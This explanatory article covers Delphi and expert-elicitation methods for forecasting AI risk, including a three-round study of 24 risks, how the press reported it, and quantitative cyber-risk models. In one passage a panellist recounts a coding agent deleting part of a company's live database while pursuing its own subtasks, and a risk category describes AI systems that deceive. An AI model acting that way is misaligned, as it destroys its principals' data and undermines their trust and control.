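| First round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 2–40 |
| Second round, everyone stays | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 3–30 |
| Second round, F and G leave | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | – | – | 5 | 1.5–15 |

When everyone stays, the median remains at 10 percent and the interquartile range narrows. When F and G leave, the median halves to 5 percent and the range narrows far more. A reader who saw only the median and range would conclude that the panel had become less worried and more united, although no expert had changed an answer. The organisers can avoid this mistake by comparing the same people in both rounds. The five who stayed already had a median of 5 percent in the first round.

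F and G are two of seven panellists, or 29 percent, and dropout on this scale is common. In three studies of cancer outcomes, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, reported losses of 9, 19 and 31 percent between the first two rounds. Chalmers and colleagues lost 55 percent. Such losses do little harm to the median if people leave at random, but panellists with unusual views may be more likely to leave, especially if organisers keep asking them to justify themselves. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping the questionnaire short and asking anyone who leaves for a last answer and a reason.

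### Learning or conformity

In the version where everyone stays, five of the seven experts moved, all towards the middle. They may have learned something from the feedback, or they may have felt uncomfortable about standing apart. That discomfort is possible even when answers are anonymous, because dissenters can still see the group's view.

The direction of the changes gives some evidence of whether the experts learned something or conformed. If the whole panel had learned from a comment that operators can run most substations by hand, nearly everyone should have lowered their estimate, and the median would probably have fallen. Movement from both sides towards an unchanged median looks more like conformity, but it isn't proof, because an expert who considers the other six equally well informed has a good reason to move towards them even without a new argument. Some extreme answers are also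 slips or passing moods, so they would tend to become less extreme if the organisers simply asked again.

The reasons panellists give for changing a forecast are better evidence of whether they learned something or conformed. If F goes from 40 to 30 percent and cites the point about substations, which was missing from F's first answer, F has probably learned something. If F's reason is "I was out of line with the others", that indicates conformity. The organisers should therefore require a sentence of explanation with every change and check it against the reasons the panellist gave in the first round.

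Fish and colleagues collected 2,298 such explanations for changed scores and could classify 2,068. In 23 percent of those, participants said they had had time to reflect. In another 21 percent, they described trying to see the matter from someone else's point of view, which the researchers called "vicarious thinking". About two thirds of these explanations referred to other participants' scores, so only about one classified reason in seven mentioned them. That may understate the scores' influence, because people don't always notice or admit that they followed a group, and in one of the three studies fewer than a third of those invited to explain a change did so.

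Reflection was a more common reason when the gap between rounds was longer. It made up 16 percent of the classified reasons in the study with a four-week gap, 25 percent in the one with eight weeks and 38 percent in the one with nineteen. The studies differed in other ways, and Fish and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the effect of the gap. For AI forecasts, new models and incidents would also appear during a nineteen-week wait, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of the feedback.

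Barrios and colleagues studied feedback that gave experts the panel's numbers rather than its explanations. In the last round of the schizophrenia studies, experts saw their own previous answer for each category and the percentage of the panel that had judged it relevant. The experts left 89 percent of their answers unchanged. Support for a category usually rose further if at least 75 percent of the panel had judged it relevant and usually fell otherwise, which suggests that people follow a large majority but not a small one.

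Another explanation for the fall is that the organisers had told the experts to keep the final list as short as possible, so a category with 60 percent support may have seemed a natural one to cut. The 75 percent dividing line might not appear in a forecasting study, where nobody has to shorten a list. Much of the movement also cancelled out. For categories above the line, the average expert switched to the majority's view on 5.5 percent and away from it on 3.7 percent, a net gain of less than two percentage points. No comparison group answered again without feedback, so it isn't clear how much of this small shift the feedback caused.

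A larger AI panel could include a control group. The organisers would pick half of the panellists at random, ask them to reconsider their forecasts without feedback, and then send them the feedback a week later. The other half would see the feedback straight away, and any extra change in their forecasts during that week would be an effect of it.

### Fixed rounds or a continuous panel

In a real-time Delphi, panellists log in to a website as often as they like during a set period. After answering a question, they see the group's current median, the middle range of answers and other people's reasons, and they can change their answer at once. The software can flag an answer far from the rest and prompt the panellist to explain it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded an early version in 2004 to collect judgments faster in tactical situations, and Theodore Gordon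 and Adam Pease published the method in 2006. Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues later found that real-time studies gave results comparable to those of studies with rounds.

The main advantage is speed, because panellists don't have to wait weeks for the organisers to compile a summary and can respond to an argument while it is fresh. However, the feedback depends on when someone logs in. The third person to answer sees a median of three answers and the fiftieth sees a median of fifty, so people who answer early and never return get little of the group feedback that a Delphi is meant to provide. A sudden event, such as the release of a much stronger model halfway through, also means that earlier and later answers rest on different evidence. With fixed rounds, the organisers know what everyone had seen by each deadline, which makes learning easier to study. A continuous panel suits a forecast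 that has to be kept up to date, provided that the software saves every answer with its date.

Some organisers also let panellists talk to one another. In the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, panellists discuss their first answers before giving a second, private estimate.

### Deciding when to stop

Consensus means that panellists' answers are close to one another. Stability means that each panellist's answer is close to the one they gave in the previous round. A panel can have either without the other. If four experts answer 2 percent and the other three answer 50 percent in two successive rounds, the panel is stable but divided. If all seven answer 10 percent in one round and 30 percent in the next, they agree both times, but stopping there would be a mistake because their shared view is still changing.

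Many researchers who claim consensus never define it in advance. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. The organisers set out to assess consensus in 98 of them, but only 72 studies gave a definition and only 64 had fixed it beforehand. Organisers reported consensus in 86 studies but had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. The most common criterion was the percentage of panellists who agreed, with a median threshold of 75 percent. Barrios and colleagues give the range in the literature as 50 to 97 percent. Reaching consensus was connected with the decision to stop in only 23 studies, while 70 ended after a set number of rounds.

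Whether the panel of seven reaches consensus depends on the criterion and on who stays. Suppose that consensus requires at least 75 percent of panellists to be within ten percentage points of the median. If everyone stays, five of the seven (71 percent) are that close in both rounds, so the panel fails. With a threshold of 70 percent, it would have passed in the first round, before anyone had read any feedback. If consensus instead means a middle range no wider than 30 points, the panel fails in the first round and passes in the second. If F and G leave, four of the remaining five (80 percent) are within ten points of the new median, so the panel reaches consensus under the 75 percent rule because two people stopped answering.

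Panel size also affects some measures of consensus. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round studies with panels of 6 to 50 people. Of the nine measures, the interquartile range depended most on panel size, so a difference in interquartile range between a small panel and a large one may reflect their sizes rather than how much their members agree. However, it was also one of only two measures that barely changed with how readily the simulated experts conformed. On most of the others, a panel can score higher for consensus because its members are compliant.

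Stability should be measured separately from consensus. Holey, Feeley and Dixon measured consensus by the percentage of panellists who agreed and the spread of their ratings, and stability by kappa, which measures how far two sets of ratings match beyond chance. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* (Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues, 2011) describes a study whose organisers stopped when the Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed no significant difference between the last two rounds. This test detects shifts that are mainly in one direction, so it can miss panellists converging from both sides.

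The test is also a poor guide for small panels. Only five answers changed in the panel of seven. If each change were equally likely to be upwards or downwards, the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent. That is above the usual 5 percent limit for significance, so the panel would have counted as stable whichever way those five experts moved. It is safer to judge stability by a limit on how far individual answers move. For low probabilities the limit should be a ratio, because A's change from 1 to 2 percent is only one percentage point but doubles the estimated risk.

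Experts usually advise two or three rounds, though Boulkedid and colleagues found very little scientific evidence for any number and warned that more rounds tire panellists and lead to dropouts. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (2025) likens fixing the end conditions beforehand to setting a hypothesis before an experiment, since both prevent arbitrary decisions during the study. In *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* (2025), the organisers required at least 75 percent endorsement in two consecutive ratings and cancelled the remaining rounds once the panel reached it. That rule guards against a brief majority, but equal numbers of panellists could still switch in each direction between the ratings, leaving the total unchanged.

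For forecasts of AI risk, it makes more sense to stop when answers are stable or after a maximum of, say, three rounds, and to report whatever agreement exists then. Continuing until the panel agrees would add to the pressure on dissenters. A policy Delphi aims to set out opposing positions, not to reach agreement.

### Records for an outside check

Medical researchers have written checklists for reporting this kind of work. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items. Under the *CREDES Criteria*, organisers should describe how they piloted the questions, draw a flow chart of the stages and explain how they dealt with a lack of consensus. To check a forecast of AI risk, an outsider would need at least the following records.

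| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Screening rules, invitations and refusals | Whether the panel leans towards one employer, field or school of thought |
| Every version of the questionnaire, with dates | Whether the event or threshold changed between rounds |
| Each panellist's answer in each round, under a code number | Who moved, how far and in which direction |
| Dropouts and their last answers | Whether departures changed the median |
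| The exact feedback sent to panellists | Whether the organisers favoured one side |
| Reasons for first answers and for changes | Whether people who moved had met a new argument |
| The consensus criterion and stopping rule, with proof of when the organisers fixed them | Whether they chose the rules after seeing the answers |

Posting the plan on a public register before the first round would prove that it was written before any answers came in. Publishing individual answers is harder, because replacing names with code numbers doesn't conceal much in a small panel. If a panel of seven included only one grid engineer, most of the others would know who wrote a comment about substations. In that case, the organisers can publish the answers without job titles and give the full file to an independent reviewer.

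## A three-round Delphi on 24 AI risks

Between September and November 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the highest figure was 21.5 percent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and the results don't show which of these the panellists expected.

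### Who answered

Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers emailed people on their own list, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and opened a form where anyone could volunteer. They could track responses only to the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. About two in five panellists seem to have come through the networks and the form, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations but didn't respond.

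Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may worry about AI more than other experts do. The design may have strengthened this effect, because panellists estimated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and few people specialise in a risk they consider trivial. The design also left some risks with far fewer raters than others. The lack of transparency in AI systems had the most raters (163), while weapons and cyberattacks had 84 and environmental harm had 34.

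About four in five panellists came from North America or Europe, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. In total, 214 people, or 79 percent of the panel, answered all three rounds, which compares well with retention in many medical Delphi studies.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

For each risk they rated, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. Someone who put 15 points on "catastrophic" gave a 15 percent chance that the risk would do that much harm by September 2030. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

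The researchers averaged the points on the top level to get the chance of catastrophe. They also numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated a mean severity, which can be the same for two very different forecasts. In this invented example, only expert A sees any chance of catastrophe.

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
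| Expert A | 5 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 3.35 |
| Expert B | 0 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 3.35 |

Between rounds, panellists received histograms of the panel's answers, other people's comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. Some clearly read this material. One quoted a line from the summary about AI having no true goals, and answered it with a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks. Another changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading the comments and deciding that such competition could be an underlying cause of quite severe disasters.

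The supplement prints only three to five comments per risk, which show that some people reconsidered but not how many. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports how far the severity answers moved between rounds, or in which direction, though an outsider may be able to work this out from the data Saeri and colleagues have posted publicly. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Panellists may have had only one chance to revise their probabilities, since the supplement labels its example of feedback on severity as coming from the third round only. Without results for each round, readers can't check whether feedback changed the 21.5 percent, or whether the 58 people who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

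The researchers applied a consensus criterion only to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. On five-point scales, panellists rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 industries. Consensus required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent.) Saeri and colleagues considered such thresholds unsuitable for answers spread over five levels, so they did not test whether the panel agreed on the chance of catastrophe, though they report that experts differed sharply on it.

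On vulnerability, the panel reached consensus in 81 percent of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference follows from the consensus rule. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the panel must have answered 5, which already meets or nearly meets the second condition. The median can be 3 even when far fewer than half of the panel answered 3.

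### Results with and without mitigations

The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity. The intervals and the figures in the last two columns are percentages.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 (16.9–26.4) | 12 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 (12.0–21.6) | 7 |
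| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 (15.1–27.5) | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 (12.1–24.8) | 11 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 (8.9–18.1) | Between 5 and 10 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, hack or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

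The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the real one and averaging each. The intervals measure how much a figure depends on which experts happened to answer, not whether the experts are right. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks overlap almost completely, so their order means very little.

These five risks don't have the five highest chances of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues put governance failure at about 14 percent, and their figures imply about 17 percent for AI systems that pursue their own goals. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives 17 percent for environmental harm. All three figures are higher than the one for false information, so Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* was wrong to single out the five for their higher probabilities.

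Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 stayed at 5 percent or more. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. Experts may consider those risks easier to reduce or know of work already under way, but higher estimates also have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

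Panellists also had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" meant. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence answers but mean little to anyone. One panellist attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress and compulsory security at AI companies. Another complained that a cost-effective effort would still leave substantial harm, and wanted AI treated like nuclear safety, where cost comes second. The drop from 21.5 to 12 percent therefore isn't an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

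For one question, all 272 experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have had 12.5 percent, so the top risk got only about twice the votes expected by chance. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The answers are closer to weights than to probabilities, and panellists may have cared about things that the severity levels don't capture.

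### A million deaths or $100 billion

A severity rubric defined the five levels for ten areas of harm. This table shortens the top three levels for four of those areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover |
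| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Harms on the same level aren't equally bad. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster paired the same $100 billion with only 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that they needed some common scale, adapted the best they could find and tested it on six experts. The infrastructure column can also put similar harms on different levels. An attack that cuts power to a million people in one city matches the rubric's example of "minor" harm, a city-wide outage, but the attack would be "severe" if the same million people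 lived in several cities.

The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after the six testers found it too low, since some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues say that a sixth level would have made the task harder for panellists, but they could have extended the severe level to $100 billion instead.

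The rubric also doesn't say whether the harm must come from one event or can build up over five years. One commenter on scams took $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five, and argued that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. An expert who accepts that should put nearly all 100 points on the top level, while one who has the same view of crime but imagines a single fraud might put none there.

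Other panellists asked what the harm should be compared with. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another described a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that these patients can't afford, it isn't obvious how many of their deaths the formula causes.

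A few such readings can affect the results because some risks had few raters. If one of the 34 experts on environmental harm gave 100 percent instead of 10, the average would rise by 2.6 points. Under pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm stayed above the 10 percent line by only about 2 points.

The rubric fitted AI welfare worst. This risk concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas covered harm to AI, so the researchers told panellists to adapt the column on human rights. One panellist thought it more than 99.999 percent likely that the risk was nothing, but feared suffering far beyond that of all factory farming if it was real. Another expected people to do harm through bad decisions based on confused beliefs about AI welfare, so the two were forecasting different events. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts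 and warned readers not to conclude from its low scores that it is unimportant. They still included it in their claim that all 24 risks had at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Why the 24 figures cannot be summed

Eighteen risks with at least 10 percent each add up to at least 180 percent, which can't be a probability. The total is too high because one disaster can count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In their supplement, they describe the list of risks as designed to avoid overlap, but in the paper they acknowledge that the categories overlap in practice.

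Some of the risks cause others. One panellist gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to races between developers and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its harmful effects belonged under other risks. These two panellists could expect the same disasters and still score the risks very differently.

Suppose one expert gives each of the 18 risks a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 10 percent if all 18 would happen together or not at all, but 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they are independent. The result depends almost entirely on how the risks are connected, which the researchers didn't ask about. Different people also rated different risks, so there is no single group whose views could be combined. The press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) warns against any overall figure.

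It also quotes Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, who found it "incredibly worrisome" that so many risks reached 10 percent. The number of risks is weak evidence on its own, because it depends on how the researchers divided them. If they had listed cyberattacks and weapons separately, experts with the same beliefs might have put 19 risks above 10 percent.

### Comparison with LEAP

LEAP's median expert gave the smaller disaster a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050. To set this beside a five-year forecast, one needs to know how much of the 62 percent falls in the first few years. LEAP's timing forecast was conditional on the event happening, so the two can be multiplied. Suppose that a forecaster who gives 62 percent also gives one chance in four that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. The overall chance by 2031 is then

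0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16 percent.

This estimate is rough, because the one in four is an assumption and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to dangerous capabilities alone. The two figures look similar, but the studies differ in several ways, some of which would raise the Delphi figure relative to the other and some of which would lower it.

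| Difference | Delphi study | LEAP | Likely effect on the Delphi figure, relative to LEAP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | At least 50 | Lower |
| Other harms | $100 billion, perhaps built up over five years, or harm to rights, democracy and so on | $100 billion in one event | Higher |
| Average | Mean | Median | Higher |
| Panel | Specialists in AI risk, including volunteers | AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers | Probably higher |
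| Scope | One risk of 24 | All AI-driven events | Lower |

Saeri and colleagues report means for the chance of catastrophe, and a few high estimates could account for most of the 21.5 percent. If seven of ten experts say 5 percent and the other three say 60, the mean is 21.5 percent and the median is 5. Readers can't tell from the mean how close the real panel was to this pattern.

It is unclear how much the choice of specialists affected the estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. For LEAP's smaller disaster, however, the median superforecaster was more pessimistic than the median expert. Superforecasters might therefore have given high probabilities in this Delphi too, since its rubric counts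 a $100 billion loss.

The difference in scope makes the Delphi figure harder to reconcile with LEAP's, because anyone who gives one kind of AI catastrophe a 21.5 percent chance must give AI catastrophes as a whole at least that much. The published figures aren't enough to measure the four causes (threshold, average, panel and scope) separately. Researchers could measure them by publishing the medians and asking the same people both questions.

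Saeri and colleagues found their results consistent "within an order of magnitude" with those from forecasting platforms. This test is loose, because any figure above about 2 percent is within a factor of ten of 21.5 percent. They also mention earlier tournaments that gave forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, and attribute the gap to their own more lenient definition. The definition in one of those tournaments required about 800 million deaths.

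### Is 10 percent intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action. They cite two documents on American dam safety, one from the Bureau of Reclamation and one about the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines. Other versions of the claim go further. The paper's conclusion and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website refer to "most" frameworks rather than "many". Thompson compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, and TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* extended the point to most industries. PPC Land wrote that American dam and water regulators legally require mitigation at this level of risk.

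A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. A dam regulator would be very unlikely to accept that chance of a failure that would kill a million people, and would probably still reject the risk if the experts' estimate were ten times too high.

But the panel's 10 percent includes a year without work for a million programmers as well as a million deaths, and no dam-safety rule was written to judge unemployment. If nine of the ten percentage points came from experts who were thinking about money, the chance of a million deaths would be 1 percent. That would still deserve urgent action, but different action from a large financial loss. A regulator can also order a dam's owner to lower the water, but a risk like "competitive dynamics" has no owner. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They even say in a footnote that 10 percent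 is a reference level for comparing the risks and not an objective threshold, which fits badly with using it as the limit of what society should tolerate.

### How the press reported the figures

Axios opened its report with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition of catastrophe further down. The summary of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) mentioned a million deaths and unspecified harm to humanity, but not the $100 billion. Readers of either opening would think the experts had forecast mass death. Leaving out the rest of the definition wasn't necessary for brevity, since NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* included the $100 billion in its first sentence and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts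 Warn* gave all three parts of the definition in its first paragraph.

The headline in International Business Times also said that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. This turns a probability into a share of people, the reverse of the mistake in the first LEAP report. A mean of about 20 percent could come from a panel in which everyone says 20 percent, or from one in which a fifth say 100 percent and the rest say zero. The wording on the researchers' own website can lead to the same confusion, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although the experts had spread points over all five levels.

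The panel's top concern was weapons and cyberattacks, not fraud and scams as PPC Land reported. PPC Land also called the probabilities "calibrated", although Saeri and colleagues had said that they summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

### Disagreement about facts, values and words

Saeri and colleagues distinguish empirical from normative disagreement. They regard disputes about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. Disputes about responsibility are largely normative. Whether the companies that supply computing power should answer for harm done by interacting AI systems depends on how blame should be shared along a supply chain, which more data won't settle. Disputes about severity are mostly about the chance of catastrophe. Experts can start from past losses when they estimate the severity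 of cybercrime, but they have no comparable record for power centralisation or dangerous capabilities.

The panellists' comments suggest that some of these disputes were about what terms meant. One panellist agreed that security flaws in AI systems would harm users but said users were not vulnerable because only developers and deployers were exposed to attack. The researchers had defined vulnerability as both exposure and sensitivity to harm, so two people who agreed on the facts could give different scores. Another panellist thought that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime. Judges have a duty and the power to deal with crime, but they don't cause it. The survey combined duty, ability and causal influence in a single responsibility score, which Saeri and colleagues list among its limitations.

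Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale. For disputes that the rounds didn't resolve, they propose adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work on the question together. Another remedy would be to ask separately about deaths, money and damage to institutions. The researchers say finer risk categories would have asked too much of panellists in a three-round study, and the same objection applies to asking about each harm separately. But if they had separated the harms for dangerous capabilities alone, readers would know how much of the 21.5 percent was a forecast of a million deaths.

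## Estimating the parts of a risk model with human and simulated panels

Organisers can split up the path to a harm as well as the harm itself. To estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack causing a large power cut, they can ask how many groups will try, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do, then combine the answers in a calculation. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a study of five American power plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

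An option that takes less work is to ask for the headline probability twice, under different assumptions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached several stated capabilities. The fivefold rise doesn't show whether the experts expected more people to try or more attempts to succeed, which someone choosing a safeguard would want to know.

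### Multiplying the parts

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have built full risk models for cybercrime with outside colleagues. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, divide each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then pick a measurable sign of AI capability, such as a score on a standard test, and experts estimate how each factor would change as the score rises. The last step combines the factors. For deliberate misuse, the expected damage per year is

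attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

If an attack has several stages and must pass them all, the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage. Experts estimate each chance assuming the attacker has passed the stage before. Without that assumption, the product can be badly wrong. For example, if half of all attackers can pass each of two stages, multiplying gives 25 percent, but if the same skilled half passes both, the true figure is 50 percent.

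Modest disagreements about the factors can produce a large disagreement about the total. In this invented example, two experts consider the power cut from the earlier sections.

| | Serious attempts per year | Chance that an attempt gets in | Chance that a break-in causes the power cut | Expected power cuts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 20 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 0.8 |

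Each of expert B's answers is twice as high as expert A's, so B expects eight times as many power cuts. With ten factors, the same twofold difference at every step would make the totals differ by a factor of 1,024. If each of the ten differences were equally likely to go either way, some would cancel out and the typical gap would be about ninefold. However, an expert who thinks AI is very useful to attackers will probably give higher estimates for most of the factors.

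Murray and colleagues allow for this by keeping each expert's answers together. Their simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. If it mixed A's estimate of the number of attempts with B's estimates of the chances of success, many of the totals would match nobody's view, and extreme totals would appear too rarely.

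Dividing a risk more finely makes the questions easier to answer and shows which stage holds attackers back. But a model with separate stages covers only the routes its builders thought of, while an expert who estimates the chance of a break-in as a whole can draw on a general sense of how often break-ins succeed by any route. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer different questions, so that the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could happen. A risk model can include an allowance for unlisted routes, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity.

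### The IDEA protocol

The team collected the estimates using the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study a question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's answers and give a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates. Panellists can question each other directly but lose some anonymity, since defending an estimate aloud usually reveals whose it is.

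IDEA does not require consensus because its last step is a calculation that works however far apart the answers are. Experts discuss their answers to share evidence and expose misunderstandings. If four experts still expect little damage after the discussion and five expect a great deal, the simulation gives a distribution of totals with two peaks, so readers can see the split.

For each quantity, experts using IDEA give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. People who have to give a 90 percent range tend to make it too narrow. In IDEA, they choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it. For example, an expert might give a low of 5, a high of 30, a best guess of 10, and a confidence of 70 percent. The analyst then fits a curve that peaks near 10 and has 70 percent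 of its area between 5 and 30.

The best guess marks the peak of the curve and can differ from its mean. For quantities such as money lost, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6,

where "lowest" and "highest" are the ends of the fitted curve. If these are 10 and 90 and the best guess is 20, the mean is 30. If the ends are 10 and 30 and the best guess is still 20, the mean is only 20. An expert can therefore lower the estimated risk by a third just by giving a narrower range.

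### Nine experts with fifty estimates each

Malcolm Murray and four colleagues first tried the approach on a single factor in March 2025. They asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers would be to succeed in developing malware with AI's help, assuming the AI could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Lorenz and Fritz later compared the panels and found that both gave higher chances when the AI could solve harder puzzles. But the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, a large gap for one factor given that the chance without AI was 25 percent.

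The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the main panel, and nine accepted. These experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They worked alone in both rounds, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between.

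The scenario had ten factors, and experts estimated each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a reason, for a total of 200 numbers and 50 reasons, and the second round doubled that. Nine scenarios of this size would need 450 estimates per expert per round. The researchers had already left out steps that attackers would complete at least 85 percent of the time without AI. Even so, a single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. Lorenz and Fritz found that the experts had left 13 percent of the spaces for reasons blank.

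Tiredness might also explain some odd answers. One expert gave the same estimate for all five capability levels, and another gave an estimate with AI that was a third of their estimate without it.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could mean that an expert is overconfident, but an outlier who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a narrow range.

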